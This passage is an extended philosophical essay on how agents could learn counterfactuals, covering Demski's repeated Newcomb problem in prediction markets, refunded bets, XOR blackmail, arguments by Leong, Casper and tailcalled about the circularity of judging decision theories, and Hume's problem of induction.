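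So an agent can act without a concept of causation, but it needs some causal beliefs before it can interpret an experiment. Those beliefs can be modest, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) emphasizes that acting makes learning much easier. People who only observe correlations do worse, and Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) note that without strong background knowledge they often learn little, even from large amounts of data.

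Agents that share the concept can still disagree about how to apply it. Price observes that anyone who deliberates treats some matters as open to choice, directly or indirectly, and the rest as fixed. The agent has to treat whatever it knows, or could find out before choosing, as fixed, because a fact cannot be both an input to a decision and something the decision settles. The division depends on the agent's situation. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because people treat the stranger's behavior as fixed. Price thinks that two agents who divide matters differently can disagree about causes without either being objectively wrong.

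Newcomb's problem is a disagreement of this kind. Everyone accepts that taking a box gets you what is in it. People disagree about whether to treat the contents as fixed, and a lifetime of opening boxes does not settle the question.

### Newcomb's problem, repeated

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses a repeated version of the problem to test whether evidence could settle that disagreement. Each round has the same boxes and perfect predictor as the Dutch book example, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent's counterfactual beliefs are prices in a logical-induction market, where traders bet on two hypotheses.

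On the physical hypothesis, the contents are already settled when the agent chooses. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, p is also the probability that the $10 is there, so taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 1 + 10p. On the logical hypothesis, the prediction would have matched whichever choice the agent made, so taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

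| p | One box, physical | Both boxes, physical | One box, logical | Both boxes, logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure to take both boxes (p = 0), every hypothesis predicts that it will get $1. When it is sure to take one (p = 1), every hypothesis predicts $10. The hypotheses differ only about the action the agent does not take, so the agent learns nothing from a round in which its choice is predictable.

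At p = 0.5, the evidence seems to favor the logical hypothesis. The agent will receive $10 or $1, as that hypothesis implies, whereas the physical hypothesis's estimates were $5 and $6. Such rounds can occur even if the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis. It then thinks that taking both boxes always pays $1 more, but it may take one box when it expects the information to be worth about a dollar. The traders who back the physical hypothesis would probably lose their money in these rounds.

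### Bets that never settle

Demski found that they need not lose it. The market has one contract on what the agent would get from taking one box and another on what it would get from taking both, and both contracts stay in force whatever the agent does.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that believers in the physical hypothesis hold most of the wealth, so the prices are 5 and 6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the one-box contract for 5, expecting it to be worth 10, and sells the two-box contract for 6, expecting it to be worth 1.

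1. The agent takes one box and finds $10. By the minimal constraint, the one-box contract rises to 10. The trader gains 5.
2. The market now knows that the agent took one box, and therefore that the $10 was there. On the physical hypothesis, the agent would have received $11 by taking both boxes. The dominant traders push the two-box contract up to 11, and the trader who sold it at 6 loses 5.

The gain and the loss cancel. If the agent takes both boxes, the contracts fall to 0 and 1, and the trader again breaks even. The same happens at any value of p, because the physical hypothesis always puts the two prices exactly 1 apart. A trader who bets on only one of the contracts wins in some rounds and loses in others, and breaks even on average if the market's value for p is accurate.

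When the agent takes one box, nobody will ever see what it would have found by taking both, so nothing forces the second contract down from 11, and it can stay there forever. The agent may receive $10 every time it takes one box and $1 every time it takes both, and still believe whenever it takes one that taking both would have earned it a dollar more. Demski left open whether traders who back the logical hypothesis must lose money steadily or could break even, but saw no way for them to profit.

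Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it might suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took it for the money. None of its observations conflicts with this suspicion. Demski agrees that learning would be impossible if the suspicion were true, but doesn't think this justifies a rule that protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary repeated problem. An agent ought to be able to learn about the five and the ten by trying both, and believing that experiments are special would prevent this.

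Under Demski's permissive theory, an agent can discard the hypotheses that experiments refute, but it must choose among the rest by how plausible they seem to it. Demski hopes a more restrictive theory would do better here, but accepts that it might do worse in a world that rewarded only experiments. A permissive agent could by luck start with the right belief about such a world, while the restrictive theory might not let an agent take that belief seriously.

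### Would the physical hypothesis really survive?

The critic who had designed a troll for every system objected that a contract on an untaken action never pays out, so two groups of traders could disagree about its value indefinitely. The highest price one group would pay would be below the lowest price the other would accept, and any price between the two would be consistent with what both groups were willing to do. If the two-box contract stays at 6 after the agent takes one box, the trader who backs the logical hypothesis keeps the 5 gained on the other contract, loses nothing, and gradually takes the physical traders' money.

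Demski replied that the market sets each price where purchases and sales balance, and that one can think of every contract as paying out overnight at the next day's price. Traders who believe the physical hypothesis learn from seeing which action the agent took, so they change their bids and the price moves.

The critic answered that this depends on how the traders trade. If each trader buys or sells a nearly constant amount, and switches abruptly from buying to selling around its own estimate, purchases and sales may balance over a wide range of prices, so the price need not move. The critic admitted that there was no independent reason to design traders like this, and that adding other kinds of traders would remove the effect. But the critic still found the possibility worrying, because a trader's starting wealth is supposed to represent how much the agent trusts a way of predicting things,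 and it is unclear what it would mean to trust a trading style.

Demski welcomed the challenge and explained that the original argument was a failed attempt to show that the physical hypothesis would lose, not a proof that it would survive. The question therefore remains open, but even if the critic is right, that would give little support to the view that agents learn counterfactuals from evidence. If the winning hypothesis depends on how a market prices claims that never pay out, the market's designer has influenced what the agent will believe about actions it doesn't take.

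The critic also doubted the use of markets here more generally. Bubbles in an ideal market burst because the real value is eventually revealed, and traders who foresee this sell early. But the value of an untaken action is never revealed. The critic suspected that such reasoning uses a time after the world has ended as a substitute for a view from outside the world, which an agent inside it does not have.

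### Refunds and their cost

A natural fix is to cancel every bet on an action the agent does not take and return the money. The same two trades then have different results.

| Trade at p = 0.5 | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the one-box contract at 5, no refund | +5 | −5 |
| Sell the two-box contract at 6, no refund | −5 | +5 |
| Buy the one-box contract at 5, with refund | +5 | 0 |
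| Sell the two-box contract at 6, with refund | 0 | +5 |

With refunds, the trader who backs the logical hypothesis makes 5 whatever the agent does. The physical traders run out of money, the prices approach 10 and 1, and the agent learns to take one box.

Refunds bring back the problem with proofs, because the price of an ordinary refunded bet is a conditional probability, which a proof can fix before the agent acts. At Troll Bridge, the agent then doesn't cross and never makes the observation that would have corrected it. The contracts without refunds avoided this because they were separate from the agent's ordinary beliefs, but that separation also kept the evidence from changing the physical hypothesis.

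Demski's contract that traders cannot split, described earlier, is meant to provide refunds without this sensitivity to proofs. It would probably still need the chicken rule, because the market refunds every bet on an action the agent is certain not to take, which makes the price meaningless. Even with that rule, Demski thinks the harmful proof would fail, because an agent that crosses might have done so for the good reason that the contract's price favored crossing. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat discussed how to construct something similar but could not quickly work it out.

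Refunds also do nothing for actions that the agent never takes. Benson-Tilsen describes a learner that shows this in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. Each trader receives a possible action as input and predicts what the world would be like if the agent took it. The agent compares the predictions for all its actions, but traders gain or lose influence only through their predictions about actions it took. In five-and-ten, a trader that predicts the ten is worthless keeps its influence as long as the agent takes the five. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural starting point and says it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

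Finally, a refunded bet measures what accompanies an action, which may differ from what the action causes. Suppose people could bet on whether someone will survive the week, with the bets refunded if that person doesn't call an ambulance. The price of a bet on survival would be low because people call ambulances when they are seriously ill, not because calling one is dangerous. A believer in the physical hypothesis thinks that relying on refunded bets in Newcomb's problem is the same mistake, since people who take one box tend to find $10 in it, but taking the box doesn't put the money there. Anyone who decides to use refunded bets has therefore already taken a position on the question the agent was supposed to learn about.

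### Experiments

Exploration helps the agent that always takes the five, but it doesn't settle the repeated Newcomb problem, where the agent has already tried both actions.

Random experiments can still mislead the agent, even though scientists use random assignment to exclude placebo-like connections. Suppose that the agent normally takes one box but occasionally tosses a coin to decide. If the predictor can foresee the coin, the agent finds $1 whenever the toss selects both boxes, just as it would if it took both without tossing a coin. If the predictor cannot foresee the coin and expects the usual choice, the agent finds $11 instead. It may then conclude that taking two boxes is better and make a habit of it. The predictor will foresee that habit, so the agent will get $1 a round.

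The unforeseen coin toss is a proper intervention, and it correctly shows that taking the second box adds a dollar to whatever is in the first. But the agent wanted to know how to choose in ordinary rounds, when the predictor does foresee its choice, and it is a mistake to assume the result applies there. Demski and Garrabrant's security guard makes the same mistake by generalizing from a single unpredictable theft. Even an agent that runs the experiment perfectly still needs to know which of its other choices the result applies to.

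### Treating separate trials as alike

Taylor described the general difficulty in a discussion with Leong. An agent in a deterministic world cannot test a claim about what would have happened in one particular situation. It can test theories by creating several situations, for instance by dropping two different weights, and assuming that the situations are alike in the relevant respects. But this assumption is an extra premise.

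Statisticians face this problem whenever they study a treatment, because they cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, complains that nobody can test the assumptions people make about such unobservable outcomes, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. A contributor to *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), an online discussion among statisticians, describes a common remedy, which is to treat the unseen outcome as missing data and estimate it from other patients, assuming that patients with the same recorded characteristics are interchangeable. The contributor agrees that this is circular, because it requires causal assumptions to reach causal conclusions, but still finds the methods useful.

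Another remedy is to stop asking about the unseen outcomes. Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, places causal inference within ordinary statistical decision theory and suggests renaming it "assisted decision making". Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, treat it as predicting the outcomes of each treatment in a finite population, using only testable assumptions.

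This is a real advance in the repeated problem, because the agent no longer needs an opinion about what it would have found yesterday if it had acted differently. The price of 11 concerns a round that is over, and it does harm only by supporting the belief that taking both boxes tomorrow would pay a dollar more. The agent can instead predict tomorrow's payoff for each action from the rounds in which it took that action, and it can test both predictions over time.

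The agent must still decide which earlier rounds resemble tomorrow's. If all of them do, taking one box is better, since it averaged 10 and taking both averaged 1. On the physical hypothesis, however, the rounds differ, because the opaque box was already full whenever the agent took one box and already empty whenever it took both. Comparing the averages would then be like comparing patients who chose a drug with sicker patients who did not, without correcting for how sick they were before treatment. So assuming that the rounds are alike comes close to assuming the logical hypothesis, and the payoffs cannot establish that they are alike.

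Menzies and Price ran into a similar problem with causes that nobody can control. They wanted to say that friction between continental plates causes earthquakes because the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale, so a model resembles the plates in the relevant sense only if the same causal processes are at work in both. Judging whether two cases are alike in this way already takes some causal knowledge.

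For most purposes, this is no obstacle. When an experimenter chooses which weight to drop, nobody has predicted the choice and adjusted gravity to match, so both hypotheses give the same answer. For the hard cases, Demski reasonably holds that it is irrational to keep expecting less money from one box when experience in similar circumstances shows that it pays more on average. A designer could build an agent that follows this standard, and it would do well against the predictor. But it would succeed partly because of a rule about which comparisons to make, and it would not have learned that rule from the boxes.

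### Learning from a teacher

An agent that cannot observe its untaken actions might ask someone who knows about them. Children do not have to touch a hot stove, because their parents tell them what would happen. One researcher gave this as a reason why people manage without much dangerous experimenting, but conceded that it may only pass the question on, since one can treat the whole of humanity as the agent and ask how it learned. (Evolution may have supplied some of the earliest answers.)

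A theorem of Eisenstat's about when agents are content to keep their way of choosing requires feedback on counterfactuals. Demski thinks an agent is unlikely to get this feedback on its own, but that in practice a human supervisor could provide some. The supervisor could not comment on every untaken action in every decision, and would have to concentrate on expectations that looked badly wrong. Demski also reports hearing that people are poor at scoring outcomes with numbers and worse at judging the total value of an action, which requires predicting everything that follows from it.

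The supervisor could supply limits on an action's value and tighten them over time, since a person may see that a choice would destroy something valuable without being able to say exactly what the choice is worth. Simple approval is easier to give, but it makes less use of the agent's model of the world and ability to plan. Demski expects any such scheme to require the assumption that nobody has corrupted the feedback.

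In five-and-ten, a teacher would solve the problem, because anyone can see the ten-dollar bill and tell the agent what it would get by taking it. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the teacher has seen only the same rounds as the agent. A teacher who accepts the logical hypothesis will say that taking both boxes would have paid $1. The contract that was stuck at 11 then falls to 1, and the physical traders lose their money. A teacher who accepts the physical hypothesis will say $11, and the agent will go on believing that it should have taken both boxes.

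Feedback is therefore most reliable where people already agree about the counterfactuals. That may be enough for a designer who only wants an agent to share ordinary human judgment about stoves and banknotes. Where people disagree, someone has to choose the teacher, and the obvious way is to pick the one whose trained agents end up with more money.

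## The circle in judging counterfactuals by their results

Counting money is enough to find the teacher whose agents end up richest, but it measures only what each agent earned in the situations it met. To conclude that one way of forming counterfactuals is better than another, we also have to say what the same agent would have earned by using the other, which is itself a counterfactual. Leong ran into this difficulty when trying to work out what counterfactuals are for, and came to think that nobody can justify them without already using them.

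### From absurd counterfactuals to a circle

Leong replaced the question of what counterfactuals are with the easier question of why people don't use absurd ones. For example, nobody expects the world to explode if Leong publishes an online post, and nobody fills in the future with random events.

1. People reject such counterfactuals because they are useless, not because they are ugly or dull. An agent that relied on them would do worse.
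2. "Would do worse" compares one possible world with another. Measuring a single world against a standard doesn't avoid this, because setting the standard means imagining a different world.
3. The comparison depends on which worlds one counts as possible. Someone might consider only two, the actual world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold.
4. That is a bad selection because an agent that based its decisions on it would perform poorly. But this is the answer from step 1 again, and checking it requires another selection of possible worlds.
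5. So an agent that starts from a set of worlds W, and builds its way of deciding on W, will judge that agents who do the same choose best. It will judge that agents who start from a different set choose badly, except where the difference doesn't affect their choices.

Suppose a writer believes that publishing a post would destroy the world. When a colleague with ordinary beliefs is about to publish one, the writer thinks the colleague is about to kill everyone. By the writer's own counterfactuals, not publishing has saved the world every day so far.

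Evidence can help correct a belief like this one. If the colleague publishes and nothing explodes, the writer has to give up the belief about the colleague's post, though perhaps not the one about the writer's own post. The circle is more troublesome in Newcomb's problem, where careful people hold competing beliefs even though they agree about everything anyone has observed.

### Two ways of keeping score

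Suppose 100 agents take one box and 100 take both, and the predictor is right nine times in ten. Ninety of the one-boxers get $1,000,000 and ten get nothing. Ten of the two-boxers get $1,001,000 and the other ninety get $1,000.

| Whose results are compared | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents, on average | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Agents who faced a full opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
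| Agents who faced an empty opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT points to the first row and asks two-boxers what philosophers call the "Why ain'cha rich?" question. A follower of CDT points to the other two rows, where taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the opaque box held. They agree on the figures but disagree about whether a two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have left with a million by taking only the opaque box, and each relies on the disputed counterfactuals to answer.

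Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the second way of scoring by distinguishing agents who do well because of their opportunities from agents who do well because of their decisions. The predictor gave most one-boxers, but few two-boxers, a chance at a million dollars, so the first row compares people who faced different prospects. Wells then constructs a new problem in which the taunt about riches is meant to work against EDT instead. The distinction is sensible, but it supports CDT here only if the contents of the box count as an opportunity in which the agent's decision played no part, and anyone who thinks the prediction depends on the decision will deny that they do.

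The "if" in expected utility has the same ambiguity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves decision theory to interpret it. The score for a whole theory is what agents would earn if they followed the theory, and that "if" needs the same interpretation.

Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise one of the betting arguments against CDT, concludes that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He thinks settling on a metric is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible metric with a plausible theory.

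A puzzle called XOR blackmail illustrates the same thing without any boxes. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements holds:

- the house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter;
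- the house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving it.

Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so payers do far better. Among all homeowners, however, people disposed to refuse lose $10,000 on average and people disposed to pay lose $10,990, because termites are equally common in both groups and only the payers send the predictor money.

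Many people think one should obviously refuse. But a contributor to *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, an online discussion, starts counting when the letter arrives and calls paying optimal. The contributor also argues that comparing decision procedures requires choosing a measure of utility, and that any such measure determines which procedure is best. In this puzzle, followers of EDT win if one scores only the people who got letters, while followers of CDT win if one scores everybody.

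*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which decision theory is better until somebody defines "better". On this view, the dispute is more like arguing about the best programming language than about the chemical structure of benzene. This goes too far if it suggests that every theory is as good as every other. A theory that required agents to burn the money in the boxes would lose on any measure that counts money. The lack of a neutral metric matters only when reasonable metrics disagree.

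Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, hopes to do better by testing theories experimentally on a wider range of problems. Greene agrees that followers of EDT tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems, but denies that this vindicates EDT, because its success does not generalize. A better theory would make its followers rich in those problems and succeed in others too. Experiments would remove some bad theories, but somebody would have to decide which problems to include, how often each one occurs, and whether to count letters or households. Those decisions could determine which theory wins before anyone runs the experiment.

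### A designer outside the world

Stephen Casper's *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* tries to avoid the dispute by changing who makes the decision. According to Casper, decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, and the idea that agents choose with an unpredictable free will only causes confusion. A designer who stands outside the agent's universe and selects its code before the game begins can use ordinary CDT without believing that a choice can affect the past, because the code causes both the prediction and the later choice. If the predictor is perfect, code that takes one box earns $1,000,000 and code that takes both earns $1,000, so the designer installs the first. Casper concludes that functional decision theory (FDT) is what results from using CDT to select code for games of this kind.

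Leong asked why the designer's recommendation should count. If CDT leads people to adopt FDT, it seems to have undermined itself, and with it the argument for adopting FDT. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Leong answers by treating the argument as part of a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. Everyone has to start reasoning from somewhere, and someone who starts with CDT finds that it recommends FDT, sees that FDT recommends itself, and switches to FDT. Leong considers this a plausible way to proceed, but allows that someone who resolved the inconsistencies in a different order, or held different assumptions fixed, might reach a different conclusion.

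Casper was not especially worried by the objection, and doubted that any decent theory always recommends itself. For any theory X, mind police could punish exactly the agents that use X, and a sensible user of X would switch to another theory before meeting them. Leong accepted this point. The point weakens the case for moving to FDT, because recommending itself was supposed to be FDT's advantage over CDT.

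Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FDT's inventors, disagreed with Casper's restatement and distinguished the most rational procedure from the most useful one to have. In his example, a being called Alpha reads agents' source code and rewards only those that choose the alphabetically first option. Code that chooses this way is the most useful to have when meeting Alpha, but that does not make choosing this way rational. Yudkowsky claims only that FDT and its relatives recommend themselves in problems where the payoff depends on which choices an agent is disposed to make, not on how it makes them.

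Many philosophers would use this distinction to argue against Casper. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents the standard view that it can be better for an agent to be irrational. Schwarz also considers it uncontroversial that an agent should commit to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction. When the time comes, it merely carries out the plan. The designer's choice is therefore a good one by CDT's own standard, but it doesn't show that an agent which made no such commitment should take one box.

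Yudkowsky also pointed out that followers of CDT who can change their code would not adopt FDT, but a procedure he calls Son-of-CDT, which takes account of a prediction only if it was not yet settled when they made the change. In his example, you suddenly learn that you will get $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now. Someone else will pay you $1,000 to keep your hand still. A follower of FDT raises the hand, but a follower of CDT keeps it still unless it had the chance to change its code more than a minute ago.

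The designer's answer therefore depends on timing, as it did for the follower of CDT that could rewrite itself before or after someone copied it. The designer would install one-boxing code if choosing before the prediction and two-boxing code if choosing after it. Casper's designer stands outside the universe and so chooses before every prediction. The designer then compares only worlds in which the prediction changes along with the code, and this choice of W determines the result.

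Leong came close to this criticism in the exchange with Casper, asking why anyone should care what a designer outside the universe would do, when no such designer exists. The best answer Leong could find was an analogy with programming a robot before sending it into many different circumstances. But anyone who decides to rely on that analogy does so inside the universe, using some decision theory.

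The analogy almost literally describes people who program robots. They choose the code before most of the predictors see it, and Casper's argument is useful to them. It offers no comparable guidance to an agent that is already running and faces an existing prediction.

Casper's argument also shows that step 5 of Leong's circle is too strong. Followers of CDT approve of taking both boxes once the prediction is in place, but before then they would pay to become agents who take one box. They rate their own kind of agent poorly even when they judge it by their own set of worlds. An agent can therefore reason its way to a different view from the one it started with, so the circle doesn't guarantee that agents will always approve of their own view. But two agents who reason this way from different starting views may still end up disagreeing.

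### An optimality argument for CDT

Leong found working on this circle lonely and difficult, and in January 2022 announced a prize for work on it in *$1000 USD prize*. The winner, who writes as tailcalled, agrees in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022) that people make counterfactuals up, but holds that causation is real and that part of the case for causal reasoning can be made less circular.

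The argument concerns people who are about to deploy an AI. They can treat the future as a function of the code they install, so write E(f) for the future that follows from installing program f. Suppose that programs f and g produce the same outputs, except that f follows CDT in some situations where g does not. In those situations, f takes the action that leads to the highest expected utility, and g may not. The expected value of E(f) is therefore higher than that of E(g), and the best program is one that behaves as though it followed CDT. (It might in fact follow some other theory that always gives the same answers.)

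The argument relies on three assumptions, none of which tailcalled considers realistic.

1. The program affects the world only through its outputs. This fails if, for instance, the code is in a public repository, where someone can read it and predict what it will do. The program may then face versions of Newcomb's problem.
2. Computation is unlimited. Applying CDT exactly would take an enormous amount of it. There may be no two programs that differ only in how often they follow CDT, and there is almost certainly no program that always does.
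3. The people deploying the program care only about the consequences of deploying it. They would violate this assumption if, say, they preferred honest code even where honesty made no difference to what happened.

The first assumption matters most to this dispute. If a program is perfectly sealed off, its action gives no evidence about the rest of the world beyond what its inputs already gave. Learning that it takes an action and considering what the action would cause then lead to the same expectations, so followers of EDT and CDT would act alike under the conditions in which the argument shows CDT is best. Once a predictor has read the code, E(f) is higher for a program that takes one box, as Casper's designer found. Tailcalled expects that imperfect seals would call for some variant of CDT, but doesn't say which one.

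The argument also still relies on a counterfactual. The deployers will install only one program, so if they install f, E(g) describes something that never happens. One reader made this objection using Oesterheld's point that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. But Tailcalled claimed only that, under the three assumptions, if you believe you can influence the world by choosing a successor, you should also want that successor to reason causally. The argument therefore needs only a single counterfactual, about which program to install, to give advice about all the successor's choices.

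Tailcalled also tried to support that one counterfactual with physics. The known laws work almost equally well forward and backward in time, yet the universe began in a highly ordered state and has become steadily more disordered. Almost no disordered state, run backward, would produce such an ordered beginning. Tailcalled argued that the most natural explanation of this history is that the universe started in an ordered state and developed forward by causal laws. A reader objected that much of this depends on strict determinism, and tailcalled agreed that this was the most likely loophole.

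Even if the argument from physics succeeds, it describes only what actually happened, so one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept all of it. Tailcalled follows Judea Pearl in treating counterfactuals as altered versions of the real causal system, which leaves open whether altering the agent's choice also alters the prediction.

### Replicating more instead of doing better

The other part of tailcalled's reply removes the comparison between worlds. One can view evolution as a process that designs agents by producing many organisms with slightly different DNA, some of which reproduce more than others. Instead of saying, as people usually do, that agents do better by reasoning causally, one can then say that agents which reason causally replicate more and so become more common. This only reports what happened, and it would be true even if causal reasoning were a side effect of whatever helped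 those agents to replicate. But tailcalled finds the causal explanation more enlightening than the bare report, and concedes that Leong's circularity may return in that explanation.

The circle becomes a more serious problem when someone tries to draw a lesson from the report. If the payoffs in the game between identical programs are numbers of offspring and every organism plays against its own clone, each cooperator leaves 2 offspring and each defector leaves 1, so cooperators take over. If organisms meet at random instead, a defector leaves 1 more offspring than a cooperator on average, so defectors take over.

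Both results are facts about who replicated more, and neither requires a counterfactual. But they favor opposite ways of deciding, so a designer who wants to learn from them must judge which population the new agent will resemble. This is easy for ordinary matters. Tailcalled observes that our ancestors faced the same causal laws as we do, which probably explains why people reason causally and is a good reason to keep doing so around hazards like stoves and cliffs. Their experience is a weaker guide to situations involving perfect predictors, which they did not meet.

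Selection by results also doesn't consistently favor one decision theory in machine learning. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well ends up following EDT. The result is trivial to prove, as Oesterheld acknowledges, since an action's average past payoff is an estimate of its conditional expectation. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that, after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in games between copies, the language model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, in 1,000 samples. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 answers.

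The arithmetic of the offspring suggests one way such training could favor CDT. If a training method rewards each copy for its own payoff, and the copies sometimes act differently, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against the same partner. A method that rewarded only choices the copies made together would favor cooperation. Whoever sets up the training chooses between these methods, and so decides which results count as doing well.

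### Whether the circle is in the definition or the justification

Leong makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people cannot justify their counterfactuals without using counterfactuals. The second is that nobody can even say what a counterfactual is without already having the concept.

Leong's reasons for announcing the prize support the first claim better. If people construct counterfactuals to get around in the world, they justify the construction by imagining that they adopt various mental frameworks and imagining the circumstances in which each framework would have to work. Both steps use counterfactuals. If counterfactuals are instead built into how people interpret the world, people can only describe them from the inside.

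Leong considers the objection that a circle in justification need not be a circle in meaning, and replies that someone without the concept of a counterfactual might manipulate the right symbols but would not understand what they were doing. Leong adds that even the rules for manipulating the symbols would have the form "if given this string, do that". This second point is less convincing, because such a rule can be written as a table that pairs each input with an output, without any claim about what would have happened. The point is stronger if it is about physical machines, since to say that a machine follows the table is partly to say what it would do with inputs it never receives. Taylor added in the discussion that two scientific theories really disagree only if they differ about some possible case, which Leong took as further support.

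Still, people do define counterfactuals without using counterfactuals in the definition. Given one of Pearl's causal models, a mathematician can say exactly what it means to set a variable to a new value and can calculate the result. Jenny's examples from computability theory are equally precise. And if Menzies and Price are right that people acquire the concept by acting, a learner doesn't need a definition.

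Some of Leong's readers thought that Pearl's models had therefore solved the problem. Leong answered that this approach belongs to CDT, which most forum participants had rejected because of Newcomb's problem. Another reader suggested that the models only move the circle to a lower level, where we can still ask why we should use these counterfactuals rather than others. Both answers leave the definition intact, but under either one we still need a reason to choose one model over another.

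The circle is therefore mainly in the justification, and it causes trouble only in some problems. In five-and-ten, someone who can see both bills will conclude that the ten is better whichever of the above standards they use. In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, the standards disagree, so a designer who wants assurance that an agent will choose well must first pick a standard for choosing well. Leong accepts this circle, arguing that the alternative is to reach a point where no justification is available.

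## Whether the circle is as harmless as the one in induction

Leong defends circular reasoning about counterfactuals partly on the grounds that people tolerate it in induction. Everyone predicts the future from the past, and almost everyone accepts this, even though philosophers have no agreed way to justify it without relying on it. If the two circles are of the same kind, critics of subjective counterfactuals are asking for a non-circular justification that no basic form of reasoning can supply. But some answers to the problem of induction depend on features that counterfactuals lack.

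### Hume's problem

Induction is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because past loaves have. In 1739 David Hume asked what reasoning supports this step. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The step relies on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
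2. Pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf is poisonous.
3. Experience cannot establish it either. Anyone who argues that the assumption has held so far, and will therefore hold tomorrow, is already assuming that tomorrow will resemble the past.
4. No other kind of argument exists, so nothing supports the assumption.

Hume thought that people expect bread to nourish them out of habit. He thought the habit serves them well, and he did not want them to give it up.

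Step 3 closely resembles Leong's circle. Past success supports induction only for someone who already trusts induction. Similarly, good results support a set of counterfactuals only for someone who already has a way to say what other counterfactuals would have led to.

### Using a rule to support itself

Max Black and Richard Braithwaite thought that an argument of this kind could still have some value, and James Van Cleve and David Papineau later defended the same view. They rely on a distinction between two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, as in "This newspaper is reliable because it is reliable." A rule-circular argument supports a rule of reasoning by using that same rule. "Most inductive inferences have succeeded, so most inductive inferences succeed" is rule-circular. Its premise reports the past, and the arguer uses induction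 only to infer the conclusion from it.

Van Cleve defends such arguments by appealing to externalism, the view that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer cannot show that the method is reliable. If induction is in fact reliable, someone who uses it to conclude that it is reliable has a justified belief. Marc Lange describes another defense, which is that we have nothing more basic than induction to appeal to, so we can reasonably demand only that induction support its own use. Deduction faces the same problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "p" and "if p, then q" but refuses to conclude q. Achilles persuades it to accept, as a further premise, that q follows from the other two, and the tortoise still refuses. Adding more premises will not get someone to draw the conclusion if they are unwilling to use the rule.

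In 1963 Wesley Salmon replied that bad rules can pass the same test. Counter-induction is the rule of predicting the opposite of what has usually happened. It has a terrible record, so its followers will conclude that it is about to do well. Schurz (2021), in *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, compares this argument with the inductive one. Both have true premises and the same structure, but they reach contradictory conclusions, so Schurz denies that either has any value as a justification. Papineau accepts that the counter-inductive argument exists but considers it irrelevant. As *The Problem of Induction* reports, he thinks the inductive argument was "not supposed to do very much". It cannot convert a skeptic, but people who already use induction can use it to check that their beliefs are consistent.

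Even induction can fail this check. Suppose a world produces the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Schurz points out that someone who always predicts the more common digit so far, and predicts 1 when there is a tie or no data, gets every digit wrong. Someone who always predicts the opposite gets every digit right. Each person can then apply their rule to the rule's own record.

| World | Verdict of induction on itself | Verdict of counter-induction on itself |
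|---|---|---|
| Patterns usually continue | It has worked, so it will work | It has failed, so it will work |
| The digits alternate | It has failed, so it will fail | It has worked, so it will fail |

The inductivist in the alternating world notices that something is wrong and has a reason to look for another method, whereas the counter-inductivist in the ordinary world gains confidence with every failure. So the inductive argument does not support induction automatically, because its premise could have been false. This does not refute the counter-inductivist, who would object to our reading of the table.

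### Adjusting rules and judgments

Nelson Goodman thought philosophers were wrong to look for a guarantee. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argued that people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows accepted rules, and justify the rules by showing that they lead to inferences people accept. When a rule conflicts with a judgment, people give up whichever they are less attached to. Goodman acknowledged that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls later named the resulting state "reflective equilibrium", and Leong appealed to it when defending Casper's argument.

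People can bring their rules and judgments into agreement and still reason badly. A gambler might expect black after a long run of red and, on reflection, endorse the rule that luck evens out. Because the rule and the judgment agree, only something outside them, such as a record of many spins, can expose the mistake.

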